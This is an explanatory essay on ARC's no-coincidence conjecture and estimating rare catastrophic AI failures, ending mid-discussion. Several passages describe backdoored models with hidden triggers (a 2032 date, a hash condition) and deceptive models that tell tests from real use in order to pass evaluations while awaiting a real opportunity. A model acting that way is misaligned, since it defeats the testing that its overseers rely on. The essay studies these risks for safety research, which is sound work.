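# If the no-coincidence conjecture is false: what follows for worst-case estimates of AI risk

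## Estimating failures too rare to see in tests

The no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems acting as people intend, proposed it. Roughly, the conjecture is that whenever a computation has a property far too unlikely to arise by chance, the property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. ARC hopes to use such explanations to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic, even when the catastrophe is too rare to show up in tests.

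A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes the resulting algorithm, and nobody can yet read it in the largest networks. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Developers can run such a system and count its failures, which is enough to estimate how often common faults occur, but they cannot derive failure rates from the weights.

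### The number to estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) sets up the problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant. The model, M, takes a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). A catastrophe detector, C, examines the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. An input distribution, D, specifies which project descriptions come up and how often. The wanted number is the probability that the detector fires:

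P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

Here, "catastrophic" describes only behaviour that must never happen in the real world, such as designing a doomsday device. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is terrible, but it is not catastrophic in this sense.

ARC assumes that running C on everything M produces, and blocking whatever it flags, would cost too much once M is in wide use. ARC adds that in an emergency with no safe fallback, blocking an action could itself be a catastrophe. Building a good detector is also hard. By default, ARC pictures C as a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time than M and can question M about its proposals, but a much more capable M might still find harmful actions that such a detector would never flag. ARC treats building the detector as a separate problem and asks how to estimate the probability once C exists.

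### Where sampling runs out

The obvious method is to draw inputs from D, run M on them and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate on D is below about 3 in 10,000.

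Clean test runs do little to distinguish one very low failure rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 will pass 10,000 tests without a failure 90.5% of the time. A model with a failure rate of one in a trillion will pass them practically always, so a clean run is only about 1.1 times as likely from the safer model. Lowering the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a trillion takes three trillion.

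Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and their forecasts of how often known misbehaviours would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rates. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. But language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At a billion a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries would happen about a hundred times a day.

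Better statistical methods can estimate rarer failures from the same number of tests. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they alter a model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample from the altered model, then reweight the results to correct for the alteration. On their benchmarks, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often developers check it, so they can use it to decide when to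 stop testing. These methods do not reach rates like one in a trillion, and importance sampling works only if the altered model actually produces the harmful output.

All of these figures also depend on the distribution from which the test inputs were drawn. Li and colleagues can correct for a shift to another distribution if they know what the shift is. Without a known link between the two distributions, as Kaur shows, a clean run on one places no upper bound on the failure rate under the other, because the harmful inputs may lie in a region that is almost never sampled in testing but almost always occurs in real use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until its input indicates that the year is 2032, and then does something entirely different. To catch it by testing, somebody has to write documents that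 pass for documents from 2032. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles leaves inconsistencies that a capable model could notice. A trigger is even harder to test for if it depends on a hash function, which quickly scrambles any input into a string of bits but can't feasibly be reversed. If the trigger is an input that hashes to a long string of zeros, testers may have no practical way to find one.

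### Estimating from structure

ARC's alternative is to work the probability out from the way the network computes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a detector that fires only when three conditions all hold of M's output. Each condition holds for one input in a million. Suppose that someone has examined M, C and D and established that the three conditions are independent, so that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. The probability that all three hold is then the product

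10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A crude estimate of how often each of the three conditions holds takes about a million samples, or about three million in total. The catastrophe itself will almost certainly not occur in those samples. Estimating its probability by plain sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs per second. The shorter calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

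ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁸ can matter, because it can help distinguish a harmless model from one that only pretends to be harmless. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model will almost never take one by accident. A model that pretends to be harmless while waiting for a real opportunity has to distinguish tests from real use, and it will occasionally get this wrong. Its rate of such mistakes could be far too low for any test to catch and still be far above the harmless model's rate of catastrophic actions, so a rough estimate would be enough to tell the two apart.

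The tester can also choose a broad distribution D. Hilton suggests that someone who cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032 might randomise the president's name and the other uncertain details, so that the distribution includes a convincing one. An estimate over the whole distribution could then account for the danger even though nobody wrote the document that would trigger the failure. The tester still has to think of the right things to randomise.

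An *explanation-based estimator* is an algorithm that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns an estimate of the network's average behaviour. ARC calls such methods "mechanistic". The *explanation* is a string that points out structure in the network. It need not be readable by people, and it may be as long as the network's description.

Unlike sampling, these estimators may not use a network's behaviour on inputs already examined to infer its behaviour on the rest. *Competing with sampling* gives an extreme case. A network takes strings of n bits, and a simple calculation from its weights puts its average output at 0. If someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. An explanation-based estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for every other input. ARC defends this seemingly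 perverse result by appeal to explanations. It believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, a short explanation of that fact exists, and the estimate should change when someone supplies it.

The *default estimate* is what such an estimator returns when no explanation reveals any special structure. For example, suppose a circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) on three random bits. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the default estimate, which treats the brackets as independent, is 1/16. An explanation that points out that both brackets use x₂ corrects this to 1/8. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes something similar for a whole network, which starts from an estimate that treats the weights as random and revises it as information about how training set them comes in.

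Default estimates can be very good, as an example in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows. For a network that computes the hash function SHA-256, finding an input that yields a particular output is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy, since one can treat the hash as random. The paper's experiments on real networks were less favourable to default estimates. They used small language models of one, two and four layers, outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and about 65,000 runs for each method. One method split the network's final internal state into two parts, treated them as independent, and paired every instance of one with every instance of the other, so that n runs gave n² synthetic ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

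### Worst case and average case

How far anyone can trust such an estimate depends on which networks the guarantee covers. A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every network in a class, including one chosen to defeat the method. A guarantee that holds on *average over networks* means the error is small for typical weights drawn at random from a stated distribution, but it can be large for a few draws. ARC's firmest results so far, on networks with random weights, are of this type. An *average over inputs* concerns how a single fixed network behaves on typical inputs. Ordinary training aims for good average behaviour over inputs, and Wu and Hilton observe that a network can achieve this and still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs.

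Plain sampling already gives a worst-case guarantee over networks. The bound of 3 in 10,000 holds whatever the weights are, because the randomness comes from the choice of tests. The bound is weak, though, and applies only to D. An explanation-based estimator can do far better, but its accuracy depends on the network and its explanation, so it has a worst-case guarantee only if every network in the class has an adequate explanation.

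The worst case matters because the networks in use are selected by training, not drawn at random. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* concedes that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophe probability. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) goes further, saying that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has optimised the weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". It accepts sampling as a way to learn what users ask for, arguing that nothing has optimised the world's data to deceive anyone.

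Some of the conditions for deception can already be measured. Williams and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every category of traditional test and 5.38% of real conversations. This measures how well a model recognises tests, not whether it exploits that ability. But a model that can recognise a test can pass it by behaving well only during tests, and training that rewards good test results would not correct this. Christiano argues that a system whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, and that training would reinforce the goal. A person with access to the training process could also plant a hidden trigger. A guarantee about typical weights would not cover weights shaped in either of these ways.

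### ARC's plan

ARC's response, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to monitor training and detect structure as it is added to the network's weights. Researchers would convert that structure into explanations and give these to an estimator, along with a description of the relevant inputs. The estimator would return a probability of catastrophic failure, and further training would push that probability down, without anyone needing an example of the catastrophe. Developers already train against failures they have found, which is called adversarial training, and Wu and Hilton note that training to lower an importance-sampling estimate is much the same. Training to lower an estimate based on structure could also remove failures that nobody has found.

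Christiano names two bets behind the plan. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he gives less than even odds. ARC relies on the first bet when it tolerates an estimator that returns the absurd answer 100/2ⁿ for a network that always outputs 1, because there should be a reason for the network's behaviour that someone could supply. That justification would fail for any behaviour that has no explanation.

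## What the conjecture says, and what it means for it to be false

ARC's confidence that every behaviour has an explanation comes from ordinary mathematical practice. Mathematicians hold firm opinions about unproved statements, and Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks what could justify them. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that all the digits from some point onwards are 0s and 1s. Gowers, a Fields medallist, is confident anyway. He argues that if the digits were biased, there would be a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. The tens of trillions of known digits show no bias.

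The argument relies on Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which says that any mathematical coincidence that looks outrageous has a reason behind it. He defends the principle by appealing to mathematical experience and limits it to sufficiently natural statements. He allows the reason to be an informal argument rather than a proof, as long as it removes the surprise.

The principle is too vague to prove or refute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a version that could be proved or refuted, and its researcher Eric Neyman set one out in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

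### The formal statement

The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*. A circuit is an arrangement of simple gates that act on bits. In a reversible circuit, every gate is a one-to-one function, so each output string of the whole circuit comes from exactly one input string. ARC considers circuits C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has *property P* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

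A *verifier* is an algorithm V that reads a circuit C and an explanation s, and accepts or rejects. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier meets both of these conditions:

- For every reversible circuit C with property P, there is an explanation s, of length polynomial in the size of C, that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

"Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Such a bound keeps the work manageable as circuits grow, whereas a bound like 2ⁿ doubles with every extra bit. The same V has to work for every n.

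ARC also specifies how to generate a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers of n gates, and each gate acts on three of the 3n wires. The wires are arranged at random in each layer, and each gate is picked at random from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. ARC doubts that the exact method matters much, but some methods would make the conjecture trivially true. For example, if every gate were a Toffoli gate, which flips one bit when two others are both 1, the all-zero input would always give the all-zero output, so no random circuit could have P. A verifier could then satisfy the conjecture by rejecting circuits made only of Toffoli gates and accepting all others.

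Property P looks contrived because simpler choices failed. ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1. A verifier needs no explanation for that, since it can run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output is 1. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Random sampling no longer works there, because it can easily miss a rare all-zero output. But ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. Under some natural ways of generating them, most compute a constant, and then neither property is surprising. A reversible circuit cannot compute a constant, because different inputs must give different outputs.

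### How unlikely property P is

Take n = 20, so that the circuit acts on 60 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros, about 1.1 trillion. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a chance of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The expected number of such hits is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The circuit has property P only if there are none, and the probability of that is about

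(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−1,048,576) ≈ 10^(−455,391).

For general n the figure is about e^(−2ⁿ).

There are far too few circuits to expect any to have P by chance. Each layer has at most 60! ways to arrange the wires and 40,320²⁰ ways to choose the gates, which makes about 10¹⁷⁴ possible layers. With 400 layers, there are at most about 10^69,600 circuits, so the expected number that have P by chance is around 10^(−385,800). But some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that negates every bit has P because it turns 20 final zeros into 20 ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some structure that explains why, and that a short string can point out this structure to a fast algorithm.

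At n = 10, however, a vast number of circuits should have P by luck alone, because the chance of no hits is about 10^(−445) and the recipe allows up to about 10^7,800 circuits. By this estimate, lucky circuits stop appearing at n = 17. These small circuits don't threaten the conjecture, because for any fixed n the verifier can try every input. For a given n, lucky circuits become plentiful again once circuits have about 2ⁿ gates. These don't threaten the conjecture either, because the verifier can then try all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs in time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

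All of this treats a random circuit as a random shuffle, which is only partly justified. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for suitable arrangements of gates, random circuits of modest depth give outputs on k inputs that are statistically almost the same as a random shuffle's. But k has to be fairly small, and property P concerns 2²ⁿ inputs at once. Random polynomial-size circuits can't match a random shuffle that closely on so many inputs. ARC accepts that e^(−2ⁿ) is not the true fraction of circuits with P, if only because its method of generating random circuits has a tiny chance of producing the circuit that negates every bit, which has P.

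A weaker bound follows from what Gay and colleagues proved. If the outputs on any two inputs are almost independent, the number of hits has mean 2ⁿ and variance about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of no hits is at most about the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 20 that is about one in a million, so circuits with P make up almost none of the 1% of random circuits on which the verifier may accept something. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, also rely on Gay and colleagues for the claim that P is rare, and then propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks.

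### Why 99% and not 100%

The 1% allowance separates the conjecture from the older question of whether two classes of yes-or-no questions, NP and coNP, are the same. *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. Whether a circuit lacks property P is in NP, since a single hit proves that it does. *coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a circuit has P is therefore in coNP, but a "yes" has no obvious short proof. The obvious way to prove it is to check all 2²ⁿ inputs. If NP and coNP were the same, every circuit with P would have a short proof that it does. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, and Hilton, answering readers' questions about the conjecture, said that ARC does too.

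Deciding whether a reversible circuit has property P is as hard as any problem in coNP, so reversibility by itself does not make circuits easy to analyse. To prove the hardness result, ARC starts with an arbitrary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one. From D it defines a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, which changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has P exactly when D never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is a standard NP-complete problem. In *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, Jordan (2013) proved a similar result about whether two reversible circuits compute the same function.

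If the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks P, any explanation it accepted would prove that the circuit has P. Every question in coNP translates into a question about P, so all of them would have short proofs, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such a verifier exists. The 100% version of the conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC thinks is false.

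The 99% requirement makes the verifier's task easier, because most random objects look random even though a few do not. Hilton's example is a long random string of bits. Almost all such strings have between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but some do not. Likewise, the verifier only has to detect non-random structure that could give a circuit property P, without establishing that the circuit has P.

An example from ARC's post shows the difference. A reversible circuit leaves the first n bits untouched and scrambles the remaining 2n with no discernible pattern. Inputs that differ only in the first n bits behave alike, so there are only 2ⁿ cases to consider, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a hit. The expected number of hits is one, and about 1/e of these circuits, or 37%, have no hits and therefore have P. Nothing else distinguishes them from the rest. The verifier must accept every circuit with P, so it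 has to treat the untouched bits as a sufficient explanation, and it will also accept the other 63%. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny fraction of random ones. An accepted explanation is thus evidence that P could well hold, but P may still be false.

In March 2025 De Bona, in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proved that, given an extra assumption, a verifier that errs on 1% of the random circuits without P can be turned into one that errs as rarely as anyone likes. The construction starts from the circuits that V wrongly accepts. Deciding whether a circuit is one of these is an NP problem, because an accepted explanation together with a hit proves that it is. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is among the hardest problems in NP, so there is a fast translation f that turns any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when V wrongly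 accepts C.

De Bona's new verifier requires explanations that V accepts for both C and f(C). If C has P, V is not wrong to accept it, so f(C) also has P and both explanations exist. If C lacks P but V accepts it anyway, f(C) also lacks P, and there may well be no explanation of f(C) that V accepts. De Bona assumes that this second check catches at least a fixed fraction δ of the errors each time the step is repeated. After m rounds the error rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ were a tenth, 153 rounds would bring it below one in a billion.

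The verifier runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, so the result does not extend to zero errors, which would imply NP = coNP. De Bona finds the assumption reasonable and thinks the stronger version should make people somewhat less confident in the original. Hilton does not see why the assumption should be true. He also finds the stronger version plausible, so even a proof without the assumption would not much reduce his confidence in the original.

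### What the negation says

Written out, the negation of the conjecture is this. For every polynomial-time verifier, and every polynomial limit on the length of explanations, at least one of the following holds:

- Some circuit with property P has no explanation within the limit that the verifier accepts.
- For some n, the verifier accepts an explanation for more than 1% of random circuits.

A verifier can easily avoid either failure alone. If it accepts everything, it never misses a circuit with P, and if it rejects everything, it never accepts a random circuit. If the conjecture is false, no fast verifier avoids both failures.

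A verifier fails even if the only circuits with P that it misses are scattered sparsely across ever larger sizes. So if the conjecture is false, it does not follow that most circuits with P lack explanations, or that anyone would come across one without an explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a false conjecture would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common", but the negation alone does not imply this.

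No single circuit can be unexplainable. If someone finds a circuit with P that a given verifier misses, they can store that circuit in the verifier with an instruction to accept it, which adds only one comparison to its running time. The same works for any finite list of circuits. So if the conjecture is false, every verifier within the 1% limit misses infinitely many circuits with P, and which ones it misses depends on the verifier. "Unexplainable" can therefore only describe an infinite family of circuits relative to a particular verifier.

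### How anyone could refute it

The natural way to refute the conjecture would be to construct a family of circuits, one for each n, prove that they all have property P, and show that they have no short explanations. But if a fast algorithm generates the family and a single finite proof shows that every circuit it produces has P, that proof can be used to give each circuit a short explanation. The verifier can be one that accepts an explanation if it is a valid formal proof, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that the circuit C has P. If the axioms are sound, this verifier never accepts a circuit that lacks P. For any circuit in the family, it accepts an explanation made up of the general proof, whose length is fixed, and a record of the algorithm producing that circuit, which is short because the algorithm is fast.

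At least for the proof-checking verifier, a refutation would therefore have to show that missed circuits exist without supplying a recipe for them and a proof that the recipe works. Mathematicians do prove existence this way, often by counting, but here they would also have to settle whether NP equals coNP. If the two classes were equal, a verifier that never errs would exist and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would thus prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that P differs from NP, where P now stands for the class of questions that a fast algorithm can answer without help, since P = NP would make NP and coNP equal. De Bona draws this conclusion and therefore expects a disproof to be very hard.

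P versus NP is still open. On 3 December 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported two proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, an algebraic relative of the problem, but these do not settle whether NP equals coNP. A conditional refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture would be easier. For example, someone might show that it fails if a particular cryptographic scheme is secure, because the security of such schemes already presupposes that P and NP differ.

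Proving the conjecture may be no easier. ARC suspects that, if true, it can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out that some large circuit has P by chance, and ARC expects that no proof can do this, even though such a coincidence would be extremely improbable. ARC thinks it is more realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

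The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) newer conjectures are more exposed to counterexamples than the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC now describes its research as resting on the *matching sampling principle*, the belief that an explanation-based estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stronger version, in which the estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. The researchers found estimators that achieve this in several settings, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle or affect the no-coincidence conjecture, which nobody had proved or refuted by early December 2026.

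### Reasons to believe it and to doubt it

Neyman bases his case for the conjecture on the calculation above. Chance cannot explain why a large circuit has property P, so something about the circuit's internal structure must. He acknowledges that this differs from the usual grounds for conjectures in complexity theory, and that it comes from the same intuition as Gowers's principle. Christiano shares the intuition and has bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC has also drawn small circuits at random from among those with P, and the reason they had P was obvious on inspection. This is only mildly encouraging, because small circuits have little room for obscure structure and the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow.

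The weak point in the argument is the step from "not by chance" to "for a reason that a fast algorithm can check". The calculation shows that a circuit with P is not a typical random circuit, but not that whatever makes it unusual can be expressed in any one fixed language of explanations. ARC says that some researchers share its intuition and others do not, and many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

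Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, is one of the sceptics. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he considers the neural-network form of the question, where the unlikely property is that at least one of the network's outputs is positive on every input. He has a hunch that networks with this property may by default have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". An obscure reason is compatible with the conjecture, which is satisfied if a short explanation exists that a verifier would accept, even if nobody could ever find it. Aaronson's suspicion would make the conjecture false only if no short string could convey the reason to a fast algorithm.

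Another objection comes from logic. Gödel showed that some true statements of arithmetic have only enormously long proofs in a given formal system but short proofs in a stronger one, a phenomenon called *speed-up*. Mathematics also contains patterns that hold for a very long time before they break. A critic can therefore say that it would be an enormous coincidence if every surprising pattern had a short explanation. On this view, weakening "proof" to "explanation" would not help, because any fixed system of explanations will miss some patterns. Critics add Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, that there is often no quicker way to learn what a simple program does than to run it. Most truths about such programs would then have no explanation beyond the result of running them.

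Hilton has replied to both points. The conjecture requires only a way to tell circuits that might have P from random ones, not proofs. It also does not promise explanations for arbitrary facts. Ten bits can specify 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten should occur by chance. The conjecture calls for an explanation only when a coincidence is far too unlikely given the number of places it could have appeared. ARC chose property P so that chance should not produce it in any large circuit. This approach counts possibilities instead of requiring, as Gowers does, that a statement be natural.

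The reply largely answers the objection from irreducibility, because a program that happens to run for a particular number of steps is not an outrageous coincidence, but it answers the objection from speed-up less fully. A verifier is still a fixed algorithm, and some family of circuits might have P because of structure that it cannot recognise but a better verifier could. Gödel's theorem does not show that such families exist, because it concerns statements about all numbers, whereas "this circuit has P" is a finite claim that can be checked by brute force. The corresponding statement for finite claims is that no proof system for logical tautologies is optimal, meaning that for each system, some other system has much shorter proofs of some tautologies. *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009) describes this statement as a conjecture. Even if it is true, it concerns systems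 that never err, whereas ARC's verifier may be wrong about 1% of random circuits.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also acknowledges that its formal statement may be flawed. A clever sampling-based verifier might make the conjecture true without explaining anything, or the conjecture might be false for a reason unrelated to explanations. ARC considers the first more likely. It writes that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false for a reason that does concern explanations.

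## Why estimators that rely on explanations must then fail, and in which direction

The no-coincidence conjecture is about a verifier, but ARC's plan for AI needs an estimator. A fast estimator that reliably distinguished circuits with property P from ordinary circuits would yield a verifier that makes the conjecture true. If the conjecture is false, no such estimator exists.

### From an estimator to a verifier

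Call an input a *hit* if both it and its output end in n zeros, and suppose that every hit is a catastrophe. Let p be the fraction of inputs ending in n zeros that are hits. For a random circuit, p is about 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million when n = 20, while for a circuit with property P it is exactly 0.

The estimator guesses p. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) contrasts estimators, which always return a best guess and revise it when given new arguments, with proof checkers, which need not return a verdict until given a valid proof. Here the natural default estimate is 2⁻ⁿ.

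Now set a threshold at half the default, which at n = 20 is 1 in 2,097,152. Suppose that some polynomial-time estimator has both of these properties:

- (a) For every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length brings the estimate below the threshold.
- (b) For 99% of random circuits, no explanation brings the estimate below the threshold.

Let V be the algorithm that runs this estimator and accepts if the result is below the threshold. V runs in polynomial time. By (a), every circuit with P has an explanation that V accepts, and by (b), V accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. These are the two conditions in the conjecture, so the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, every polynomial-time estimator must lack (a) or (b).

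This argument is inferred from the definitions in the Alignment Research Center's post on the conjecture and does not appear there. The post does describe V as a verifier for heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) states the no-coincidence principle in terms of estimators, as the claim that for every mathematical expression, some heuristic argument can adequately explain it to the estimator. This is a general form of (a), but the principle has no counterpart to (b). Without (b), (a) is trivial, since an estimator that always returns 0 satisfies (a).

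Neither property requires much accuracy. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one in 10,000 random circuits at n = 20 has a hit rate more than 10% away from the default, and the share would be far smaller if random circuits behaved like random shuffles. An estimator could therefore be wrong by up to 40% of the default in either direction and still have both properties. It could also work in any way. ARC wants its estimators to be mechanistic, a word that Hilton and colleagues acknowledge has only an informal definition, but the argument doesn't use that requirement. If the estimator makes random choices, V does too, but a deterministic algorithm can replace V under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

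The converse also holds. Given a verifier that makes the conjecture true, an estimator that returns 0 when the verifier accepts and 2⁻ⁿ when it rejects has both properties. But nobody should trust this estimator with a safety decision. It returns 0 for all of ARC's circuits that leave the first n bits untouched and scramble the rest, though only about 37% of them have no hits. The others have a hit rate of at least 2⁻ⁿ, and the average over all of them is the same as the default. An estimator that returned this average would stay above the threshold on all of them, and so would lack (a) even if the conjecture were true.

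A proof of the conjecture would therefore not by itself give the Alignment Research Center (ARC) an estimator it could rely on. A disproof would rule out every fast estimator with both properties. It would also contradict ARC's claim in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that, although heuristic estimates are sometimes badly wrong, a more sophisticated argument would explain each failure. If the conjecture is false, no fast estimator can use all the arguments needed for circuits with property P without also giving wrong estimates in response to misleading ones.

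### False alarms and false assurances

An estimator that lacks (a) gives false alarms. For some circuit that never has a hit, no short explanation brings the estimate below the threshold. At n = 20 the estimator might return the default of about one in a million. If the circuit ran a billion times a day, that estimate would imply about 950 catastrophes a day, though none would ever occur.

Christiano and colleagues give an example from number theory of how far off a default estimate can be. They ask whether a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers. If being a cube and being a sum of two cubes were independent, solutions would be rare, but there would almost certainly be some. In fact there are none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, and no small solutions exist. An estimator without this argument would put the probability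 of a solution near 1, when it is actually 0.

For an AI developer, a false alarm means withholding a safe system or paying to retrain it. Training networks to get low estimates would favour those whose safety has an explanation over equally safe ones that lack one. False alarms would also weaken ARC's proposed way of telling a harmless model from one that only pretends to be harmless, because it depends on the harmless model getting a very low estimate. If both models get the default estimate, the method cannot distinguish them.

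An estimator that lacks (b) gives false assurances. For more than 1% of random circuits of some size, a misleading explanation pushes the estimate below the threshold. At n = 20, nearly all of these circuits produce a hit on about one in a million inputs, but the estimate is less than half that rate and perhaps 0. A developer who relied on it could deploy a system that fails hundreds of times a day.

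A misleading explanation can be entirely true. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1 and nobody knows which. The default estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. They expect this to happen occasionally by chance, and they expect anyone who searches for misleading arguments to usually succeed. Training a network to lower its estimated risk is a similar search, since a misleading explanation lowers the estimate just as real safety does.

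In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. The heuristic estimate correctly predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, but the first was not found until 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481. An estimator that treated two centuries without a known solution as an explanation for why none exist would have given false assurance.

A designer can always avoid false assurances by building an estimator that accepts only formal proofs as explanations. If the conjecture is false, that estimator will raise false alarms on infinitely many circuits, although such circuits could be rare. Christiano and colleagues wanted an estimator that was more flexible than a proof checker but still rejected spurious arguments. In 2022 they knew of no precisely defined estimator of this kind.

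### Certifying safety and showing danger

Property P says that something never happens. Showing the opposite, that a circuit is more dangerous than its default estimate suggests, is easier in one respect, because under a standard assumption short evidence for it exists whether or not the no-coincidence conjecture is true. This is also an inference from a well-known theorem, not a claim ARC makes.

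An ordinary circuit at n = 20 has about a million hits, so a single hit rules out P but is not a sign of unusual danger. Evidence of unusual danger has to show many more than a million hits.

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised a way to do this in 1986, the *set lower bound protocol*. It lets a fast checker confirm that a set is large without counting its members. Suppose that n = 20 and a dangerous circuit has 16 times the usual number of hits, or 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million). The checker picks a random function that assigns each input one of 2²⁴ labels, picks a random label, and asks for a hit with that label. Such a hit exists at least half the time for the dangerous circuit, but at most about one time in 16 for an ordinary one. The checker asks 100 times, with a new function and label each time, and concludes that the set of hits is large if at least 25 answers are correct. An ordinary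 circuit has less than one chance in ten million of passing, however clever the person answering, and the dangerous circuit has less than one chance in 100,000 of failing. The answers total at most 500 bytes.

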